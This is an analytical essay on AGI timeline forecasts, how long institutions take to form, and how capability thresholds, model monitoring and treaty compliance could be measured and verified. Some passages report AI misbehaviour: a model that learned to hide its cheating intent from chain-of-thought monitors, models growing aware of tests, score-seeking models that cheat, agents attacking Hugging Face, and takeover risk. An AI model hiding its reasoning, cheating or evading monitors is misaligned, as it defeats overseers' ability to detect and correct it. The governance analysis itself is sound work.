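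Treaties are also slow. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text in September 2026, but it was not yet a treaty.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who wrote a US government-commissioned assessment of AI risk, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a US-China treaty won't happen on the present course. They told Liron Shapira, in the interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the Senate would have to ratify it and that nobody can yet verify Chinese compliance with confidence. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but a successor can abandon them just as easily. The Harrises expect the US and Chinese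 presidents to negotiate directly after an AI disaster with a large death toll, and want the means of enforcing a deal ready by then.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that required them to notify one another of such accidents. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. In February, UK AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would double about once in the time it took to agree on notification and about 20 times in the time it took to agree on safety.

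## How soon general intelligence may arrive, and what the dates imply

A treaty that takes eight years to agree would come too late if general intelligence arrives in two years, but well in time if it arrives in thirty. Forecasts in use in 2026 cover that whole range. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and many of them are also predicting different events, so their dates differ more than their views on AI progress do.

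### Different dates for different events

Demis Hassabis told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In July 2026 he wrote that it was probably "only a few short years away". In August, the month he stopped running Google DeepMind, he estimated two to three years in a Wall Street Journal profile, which appears in Mint as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He thinks current models still fall short of the brain in several ways, in that they don't keep learning from experience, lose track of information during long tasks, and make basic errors of logic.

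In June Amodei said that "powerful AI" is likely if scaling laws, the regular gains from using more computing power, hold for another year or two. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI could meet that target while its models remained poor at many other jobs.

One of the AI Futures Project's milestones is a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research. A later one is AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In November the group's forecasters all said the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave the later milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Zvi quotes these figures in *Quickly, There’s No Time* but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat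 below 50%.

The longest timeline among the prominent 2026 forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked its panelists when most of them would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must pass the institute's occupational test and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

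| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, if nobody slows development |
| Dario Amodei | June 2026 | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Likely if scaling laws last another year or two |
| OpenAI | Stated target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | August 2026 | All the brain's cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
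| Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI co-founder | October 2025 | AGI | About ten years away |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | Late 2023 | Every occupation could be fully automated | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |

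Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task and when they would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Yet the two forecast dates were 69 years apart.

Some sceptics give no date. Yann LeCun, for example, expects that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has bet that by the end of 2027, AI won't be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks, which include writing a book of Pulitzer quality and making a discovery of Nobel quality. Even if Marcus wins, OpenAI could still have its automated researcher three months later.

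The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median probability of 80% that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the panel gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to separate questions don't have to combine neatly.

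The panel gave a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, so it would be wrong to conclude that nothing will happen before 2050. Reporting that "experts expect AGI in 2050" would also overstate the panel's confidence. Panelists also had to predict one another's opinions, and people may take years to agree that a machine qualifies as AGI. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question to the same panel for a similar reason.

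### How fast the evidence is moving

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, run models on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They first found that this length doubled every seven months. For recent models, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months. The horizon would grow about threefold in a year at the first rate and tenfold at the second.

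The measure becomes imprecise once a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks in a set. If those tasks take a person two days, the model's horizon might be three days or three months. METR (2026) added more tasks in January and expected to change its methods again to keep up. METR's figures may also understate how long some tasks take a typical expert. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method, people had an eight-hour limit and METR counted only the times of those who finished.

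Success half the time isn't enough for most jobs, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. Its median expert expected this by 2030, and its median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, by 2028. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings away, which would take about five months at the faster rate and ten at the slower one. Either the trend will soon slow or both groups' forecasts are too late.

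The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In August the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year. Steady growth on this index can still have large effects. The group found that the leading AI company's annual revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise.

The index can only include models that outsiders know about. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew on the company's unreleased models. Over 11 weeks, METR staff examined scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of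 the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI adds the other 0.8.

This is the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it is less precise than "twice as fast" suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds METR's own cautions that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period and that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

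Anthropic employees think AI helps them even more. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, but the answers could be right without contradicting its estimate. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and half to waiting for training runs, which it can't speed up. The project then takes about 54% as long as before, so research goes only about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI made the work instant, research would go at most twice as fast unless AI also shortened the waiting.

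### Help is not yet a self-sustaining loop

Many of the shortest forecasts assume that AI will soon accelerate its own development much further. For that to happen, each improvement has to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement of the same size needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress accelerates. If it needs three times as much, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows even though AI is helping.

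METR's figures don't show which case applies. Its staff saw no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and weren't confident. Employees told them that AI still mainly assists with research rather than doing it alone, although there are signs that this will change soon. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). At Google, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis, credits self-improvement with the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). No outsider has published a comparable check on that claim.

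The AI Futures Project's August forecast depends heavily on its assumptions. Its milestone was an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that AI made software engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that the milestone corresponded to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and points to spring 2028.

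If AI had made engineers only 1.2 times as fast, the same calculation would give spring 2029. If the starting speed-up was right but the gain doubled every ten months, it would give early 2030. All of these inputs are reasonable, and the resulting dates differ by nearly two years.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would progress on recent benchmarks. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. In the spring of 2026, the institute's experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure for Mythos Preview that was within 20 minutes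 of that prediction. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Specialists who follow the companies closely have also underestimated AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

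Predictions about what AI will do outside tests have more often been too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In March 2025 Amodei said AI might be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Fifteen months later, he wrote that it was writing most of the code at major AI companies, a smaller share at far fewer employers. His January 2025 forecast that AI could surpass nearly all people at nearly everything within two to three years is not yet due.

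*AI 2027*, the scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has proved fairly accurate. In August the group estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed the scenario predicted. The scenario had been about right on the automation of coding and on China's lag behind the United States. It had wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and that leading American companies would have secured themselves against insiders and major criminal groups.

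The group has moved its own dates much earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his date for a superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027 because of METR's November assessment. Zvi thinks people who made such large changes should have made them months earlier, when the companies were already describing the acceleration. But dates this sensitive to one assessment could move later again if the next one is disappointing.

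80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also finds that estimates have shortened in recent years, across all five kinds of experts it reviews. Over four years, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus cut their estimate of the time until AGI from about 50 years to about five. The review concludes that none of the groups is especially reliable, and that their forecasts neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

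### What forecasters stand to gain

A chief executive who says AGI is close may find it easier to attract investors and recruits. Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Anthropic invited METR to study its progress while preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors could welcome evidence that its models were improving twice as fast.

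But an executive who warns of disaster also invites regulation and lawsuits, so self-interest doesn't explain everything these leaders say. Selection probably matters as much, because people who thought AGI was a century away had little reason to start a company to build it. The leaders' forecasts can therefore be sincere and still come from a group unusually inclined to expect AGI soon.

LeCun has a stake too, because his company is developing an alternative to the language models he considers inadequate. Superforecasters have less to gain from any particular date, although most lack technical expertise and can't see unreleased models. These interests and limitations are a reason to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can examine and less to what an executive says he feels, but they don't show that any forecast is wrong.

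### How long institutions take

Amodei worries that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. Past cases give a rough idea of how long different institutions need. The last column of the table shows when each would be ready if work began in December 2026 and took as long as its precedent.

| Institution | Precedent | Time taken | Ready |
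|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards body | Hassabis's July 2026 proposal to the companies' planned launch around the new year | About 6 months | Mid-2027 |
| State transparency law | California's frontier AI law, early 2025 to January 2026 | About 1 year | Late 2027 |
| National regulator created after a scandal | US audit regulator, from Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 to April 2003 | 17 months | Spring 2028 |
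| Arms treaty between two powers | SALT I, November 1969 to October 1972 | 3 years | Late 2029 |
| International agency | IAEA, from Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to July 1957 | 3.6 years | Mid-2030 |
| Detailed law for many countries | EU AI Act, from its draft in April 2021 to the start of fines for general-purpose models in August 2026 | 5.3 years | Spring 2032 |

If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, only a voluntary body and perhaps a simple law would be in place before a superhuman AI researcher exists. A regulator set up as quickly as the one created after Enron would start work slightly after OpenAI's target date. On Hassabis's dates, a national regulator would probably be ready in time, but an international agency would not. If AGI arrives in 2050, a law as slow as the EU's could go through the whole process four times before then.

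The table may be too optimistic because, apart from the planned standards body, it includes only precedents that came into being, and many proposed laws and treaties never do. California's law also followed a broader bill that the governor had vetoed, so legislators had earlier work to build on. But the same is true now, since Congress has bills in front of it and leaders from 20 countries have asked governments to explore creating an international institution. Governments that agree on a draft before a crisis can move much faster when one comes.

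A voluntary body that opens in mid-2027 might also lack the good tests, staff and access to unreleased models it needs to do useful work. The institutions that can be set up fastest tend to have the least power, so forecasts of an early arrival are a reason to start with them while legislators work on something stronger.

### Why a long wait doesn't excuse inaction

If the government spent $100 million a year on testing AI, ten times the current budget of its testing centre, and AGI didn't arrive until the end of 2051, the testing would cost $2.5 billion over 25 years, before inflation. That is about 1.2% of the roughly $205 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure.

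Money spent on preparation would be useful even before general intelligence arrives. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being generally intelligent, and a hospital needs protection from an AI that is good at hacking, whatever else it can do. Reporting channels, trained inspectors and legal powers to demand information would help with such systems now and remain useful if more capable ones arrived. Particular tests would become obsolete much sooner, so there is little point in writing a detailed test in 2027 for a model that may appear in 2050.

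Forecasts that general intelligence is decades away weaken the case for measures with large downsides. A ban on large training runs that began now and lasted until 2050 would give up 24 years of possible medical and economic benefits. Someone who accepts the institute's panel forecast could reasonably support incident reporting and oppose the ban.

### Why a short one doesn't settle the case for slowing down

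A person who expects AGI in 2028 might want to slow its development, or to speed it up so that the United States gets there before China. The expected date alone doesn't justify either choice, so anyone arguing for a slowdown also has to show that AGI would be dangerous if it arrived on schedule, that people would use the extra time to reduce the danger, that enough developers would take part, and that the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks.

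Amodei, for example, was already forecasting a short timeline in January 2025, but he didn't call for a slowdown until September 2026. By then, he could also point to the Hugging Face attack and to a good use for the extra time.

Paul Christiano's case for a slowdown, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), likewise relies on more than a date. He expects much faster progress within a year or two, but he also argues that current training methods produce models that seek high scores and will cheat to get them, and that nobody has a reliable fix. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as possible. He therefore thinks they should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to brake later. LeCun would reject most of these premises, and would oppose the slowdown even if he believed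 AGI was two years away.

Short forecasts do strengthen one practical argument for slowing down. If METR is right that Anthropic has doubled its pace, halving it would return the company to its speed in 2024 and 2025, which few people thought slow at the time. A milestone 12 months away at the present pace would then be 24 months away. Going by the table, a voluntary body and a simple law could be in place within 12 months, and the extra year would allow time for a national regulator as well. The extra year would be worth little if Congress were deadlocked throughout it, or if developers elsewhere didn't slow down.

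The AI Futures Project's dates assume that everybody develops AI as fast as is technically feasible, so a successful slowdown would make the dates wrong without discrediting the method behind them. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail if the crucial events came later. A plan that avoided both problems would begin with the least burdensome measures and tie the more burdensome ones to what models can do, so nobody would have to guess the year correctly. It would still need a reliable way to tell when a model had reached the agreed level.

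## Whether capability and compliance can be measured

A rule tied to capability needs a measurement that competing developers accept and a way to catch a developer that reports one model while secretly training a stronger one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each proposed a different measurement, and relying on any one alone would mislead regulators.

### Training compute

Amodei would require outside tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A developer can calculate how much computation a model will need before training starts by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the training time. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

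But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers, who track AI progress, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Some later estimates put the decline at around sixfold a year, which is faster. The table shows how the number of operations needed to train a model that takes 10²⁶ today would fall.

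| Compute needed for the same performance | Operations needed two years later |
|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Halves every 8 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Halves every 5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Falls sixfold every year | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could match today's model with less than 3% of the compute. The new model would fall below both a 10²⁶-operation threshold and the EU's lower one.

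Lawmakers also have a reason to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review, reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations. This makes sense if the law should cover only the leading developers, but if it should cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed international agreements that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

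Developers can also improve a model without adding much to its compute count. According to Ansari, they can fine-tune an existing model, train a small model to imitate a large one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or let it compute for longer when it answers a question. Ansari adds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures that companies report.

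### Benchmark scores

Hassabis's proposed standards body would define frontier models by their benchmark scores. Benchmarks measure what a model does, regardless of how much its developer spent on training it. Unlike compute or perplexity, they can also test a dangerous ability directly, as UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks do.

A score also depends on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small, game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. The score was 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. If a law set the threshold at 80%, it would cover the model only under the second set-up.

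The standard set-up is fairer for comparing developers. A test for danger should use the best set-up available, because a criminal trying to misuse the model would look for it. A standards body would therefore have to specify the software as well as the questions, and update that software whenever somebody found a better way to run the model.

Models also outgrow tests quickly. When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, that model ranked fifth of the 136 models Epoch tracked when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and now ranks 91st of 242. It scores 54% on ARC-AGI-1, 4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 12% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. The best scores on these tests are now 99%, 96% and 100%.

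A test on which the best models score perfectly can still identify a model that has passed a fixed threshold, but it can't show how far past it the model is. The body would need harder tests for that, and people find it difficult to write questions near the limit of their own knowledge. When Epoch revised FrontierMath in June, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

A threshold tied to the best models would also apply to different companies from one quarter to the next. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's combined capability index for about a year, but the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

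### Perplexity

As a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a text has N tokens, and the model gave the correct ones the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its log-perplexity is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity* explains that lower scores are better and that the lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that is always certain and right.

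Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published scores for the company's models on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The scores measure how well the models predict a sample of OpenAI's code that the models didn't see in training. Microsoft then ran one of its own models on the same sample. The third column below converts each score into the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

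| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | Pachocki's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | Not discussed |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Possible future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

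The differences in perplexity look small, but Pachocki argues that large and surprising new abilities have accompanied them. A developer can compute the score during training, before the model becomes a product. The score also reflects more efficient training, which a compute threshold misses. For that reason a METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", as quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

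Scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 4,000 bytes of code equally well, so that the sum of −ln p is 800 for both. If one company's tokeniser cuts the code into 1,000 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other company's tokeniser cuts it into 800 longer tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 1.00, and that model would appear to be years behind.

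Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead. Both models in the example would then score about 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft's result can be compared directly with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser and OpenAI lent it the test text. A company with a different tokeniser could use Suleyman's measure, but it would still need a shared test text.

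The choice of text also matters because models best predict the kinds of text they were trained on most. Pachocki points out that code is a poor test of the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. A developer near an agreed limit could exploit this by leaving most code out of the first stage of training and adding it later. The official score would then understate what the model would soon be able to do.

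### What a perplexity score says about danger

Perplexity misses much of what developers do after the first stage of training. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, makes models drastically more capable without improving their perplexity. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have treated GPT-4, a chatbot, the same as GPT-5.2, a much more capable reasoning model.

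A score also doesn't show which abilities a model has. Two models could predict OpenAI's code equally well while only one knew enough biology to help someone make a weapon. Pachocki claims only that new abilities tend to appear as perplexity falls, and that nobody may be testing for some of them. On that view, a limit of 0.70 would be a point at which to stop and test thoroughly, but it wouldn't imply that a model just beyond it was dangerous.

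Even this use assumes that lower perplexity causes the new abilities. Zvi accepts that OpenAI's model made its mathematical breakthroughs at about 0.76, but notes that almost everything else about the models was improving too. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph may come partly from how the company took its measurements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers separately caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

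Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model couldn't reach a log-perplexity of zero. A model that improves from 0.8 to 0.7 has closed half the remaining gap if the lowest achievable score is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the lowest achievable score, so evenly spaced limits would become looser over time.

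The three measurements fail in different ways, so there is reason to combine them. Regulators could use planned compute to decide which developers must report, perplexity to decide when a developer must stop and test, and benchmarks to look for particular dangers. But a combined system would need more companies to publish their scores. Zvi wants Anthropic to do so, and complains that it prefers tests of particular abilities but hasn't named a concrete alternative. He also thinks securities law may make publication difficult until mid-December, because Anthropic only recently sold shares to the public.

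### Why monitorability is hard to certify

OpenAI would let developers pass the first threshold only if people could still monitor their models. Developers now monitor models largely by reading their chain of thought, usually with the help of another AI model. Pachocki's example of the milestone developers should have to reach is a successor to these monitors. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the proposal doesn't define the milestone or specify how to measure it or who would verify it.

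Testers can plant misbehaviour and count how often a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches all of 300 independent cases, the testers can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of cases like those. The test doesn't measure how well the monitor catches kinds of misbehaviour that they didn't think to plant. Before July, for example, few testers would have planted a case in which hundreds of agents worked together to attack another company.

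A model's written reasoning can also differ from the process that produces its behaviour, and training can increase the difference. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for revealing in its chain of thought that it intended to cheat. The model learned to hide its intention and continued to cheat. A certificate that rewarded innocent-looking reasoning could lead developers to make the same mistake.

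Pachocki expects that as models' perplexity falls, they will become more aware of being tested and current methods of checking their alignment will work less well. If he is right, the evidence for a certificate would weaken just as developers approached the threshold that required a certificate.

An inspector could more easily check a developer's practices, such as whether it keeps complete logs, avoids training its models to make their reasoning look harmless, and lets an outside team plant misbehaviour without warning to test its monitoring. These practices would be useful evidence of competent monitoring, but they wouldn't prove that the next model was free of hidden misbehaviour, so each new model would need its own examination.

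### What outsiders can see

These measurements are useful only for models that outsiders know about. A rival state could report a modest model while training a stronger one elsewhere. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten ways of detecting such violations by how much cooperation they require. Satellites require little or no cooperation, inspections require the suspected country's permission, and some checks require special rules for advanced chips.

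Large data centres are hard to conceal because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that American commercial buildings that small rarely have the kind of cooling towers it would need. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside.

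One program for finding data centres in satellite images identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. It was tested on very few smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better than published research. Koopmanschap and Barten still conclude that data centres with fewer than 10,000 chips are much harder to detect, even when the owner isn't trying to hide them.

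More efficient training makes large training runs harder to detect. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 80 days now takes about 36,000 H100s, and a site of that size should be visible by satellite. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, about 1,000 H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time two years later. Inspectors who could enforce an agreement using satellite images in 2026 might have to search ordinary commercial buildings by 2028.

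Electricity records have the same limitation. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for investigators to examine individually. A site using a hundredth as much power is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary business customers. A state could also hide a large site in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter for this reason.

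Investigators can also count chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest and leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, if one exists. A million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

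New chips are easier to track than old ones because only a few factories make them. If governments recorded every chip from the factory to its data centre, they would mainly have to search for chips sold before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine whether the United States and China would accept such a system, or how each would check that the other was applying it properly.

### What requires access

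A satellite image of a known data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors need the operator's cooperation to find out. Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips at once if a country let them in. Inspectors could also check that chips were powered off, which is much easier than checking what thousands of running chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten would therefore have inspectors shut down any chips whose use they couldn't verify.

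In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose combining six largely independent checks on anyone who uses thousands of chips for several months. Three involve technology: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

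They found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but based them on published research, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews rather than a working system. They expect that states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. The three checks that rely on people are closer to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, together they would expose seven violations in eight. Their failures might be linked, however, because a government that can frighten employees into silence can also coach them for interviews.

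Power use could help inspectors distinguish training from other work. Ansari reports that programs have identified AI training with 95% accuracy using signals such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operator wasn't trying to fool them. Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 computing jobs break the rules, and the program classifies 95% of both legal and illegal jobs correctly. It will flag about 10 illegal jobs and 50 legal ones, so five out of six alarms will be false. As of April, Ansari had found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training.

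More recent research is still at a small scale. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) models an operator that secretly replaces its declared work with a training run, while an inspector reads a power meter that the operator can't control. The model uses power values for a single accelerator board. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports measurements of the current supplied to a real Nvidia H200. A frontier data centre has tens of thousands of such chips, and a determined operator might run other work to disguise the signal.

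### Checks that protect secrets

Companies and governments won't let a rival's inspectors copy their models or customers' data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could confirm compliance without exposing such secrets. Many of these tools use a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash.

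*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and record hashes of all the traffic. The operator couldn't later substitute a false record, because its hashes wouldn't match the recorded ones. The basic design wouldn't cover traffic between chips inside the building, but additional devices could.

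Inspectors could check training by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals and give inspectors a hash of each copy. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training for those intervals, and see whether they got the same result. If a developer falsified 20 of 1,000 intervals, repeating 100 of them would expose the fraud about 88% of the time. But the repeated training would have to run on computers that both sides trusted, and Ansari finds that researchers haven't yet developed a secure and efficient version. A developer could also leave a secret run out of the record, so inspectors would still have to account for all the chips.

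Checking a chip's location is simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip sold to Germany hadn't ended up in China, but not which building it was in. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

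The table gives Ansari's ratings for some of the main methods. "Near-term" means that engineers could build them without fundamental research.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in April 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Number and type of chips, and whether they are running | Usable now | Needs permission; can't watch continuously |
| Cloud companies' records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Usable now | Leaves out developers' own chips |
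| Power monitoring | Rough scale of computing | Usable now; near-term for identifying AI | Error rates unknown |
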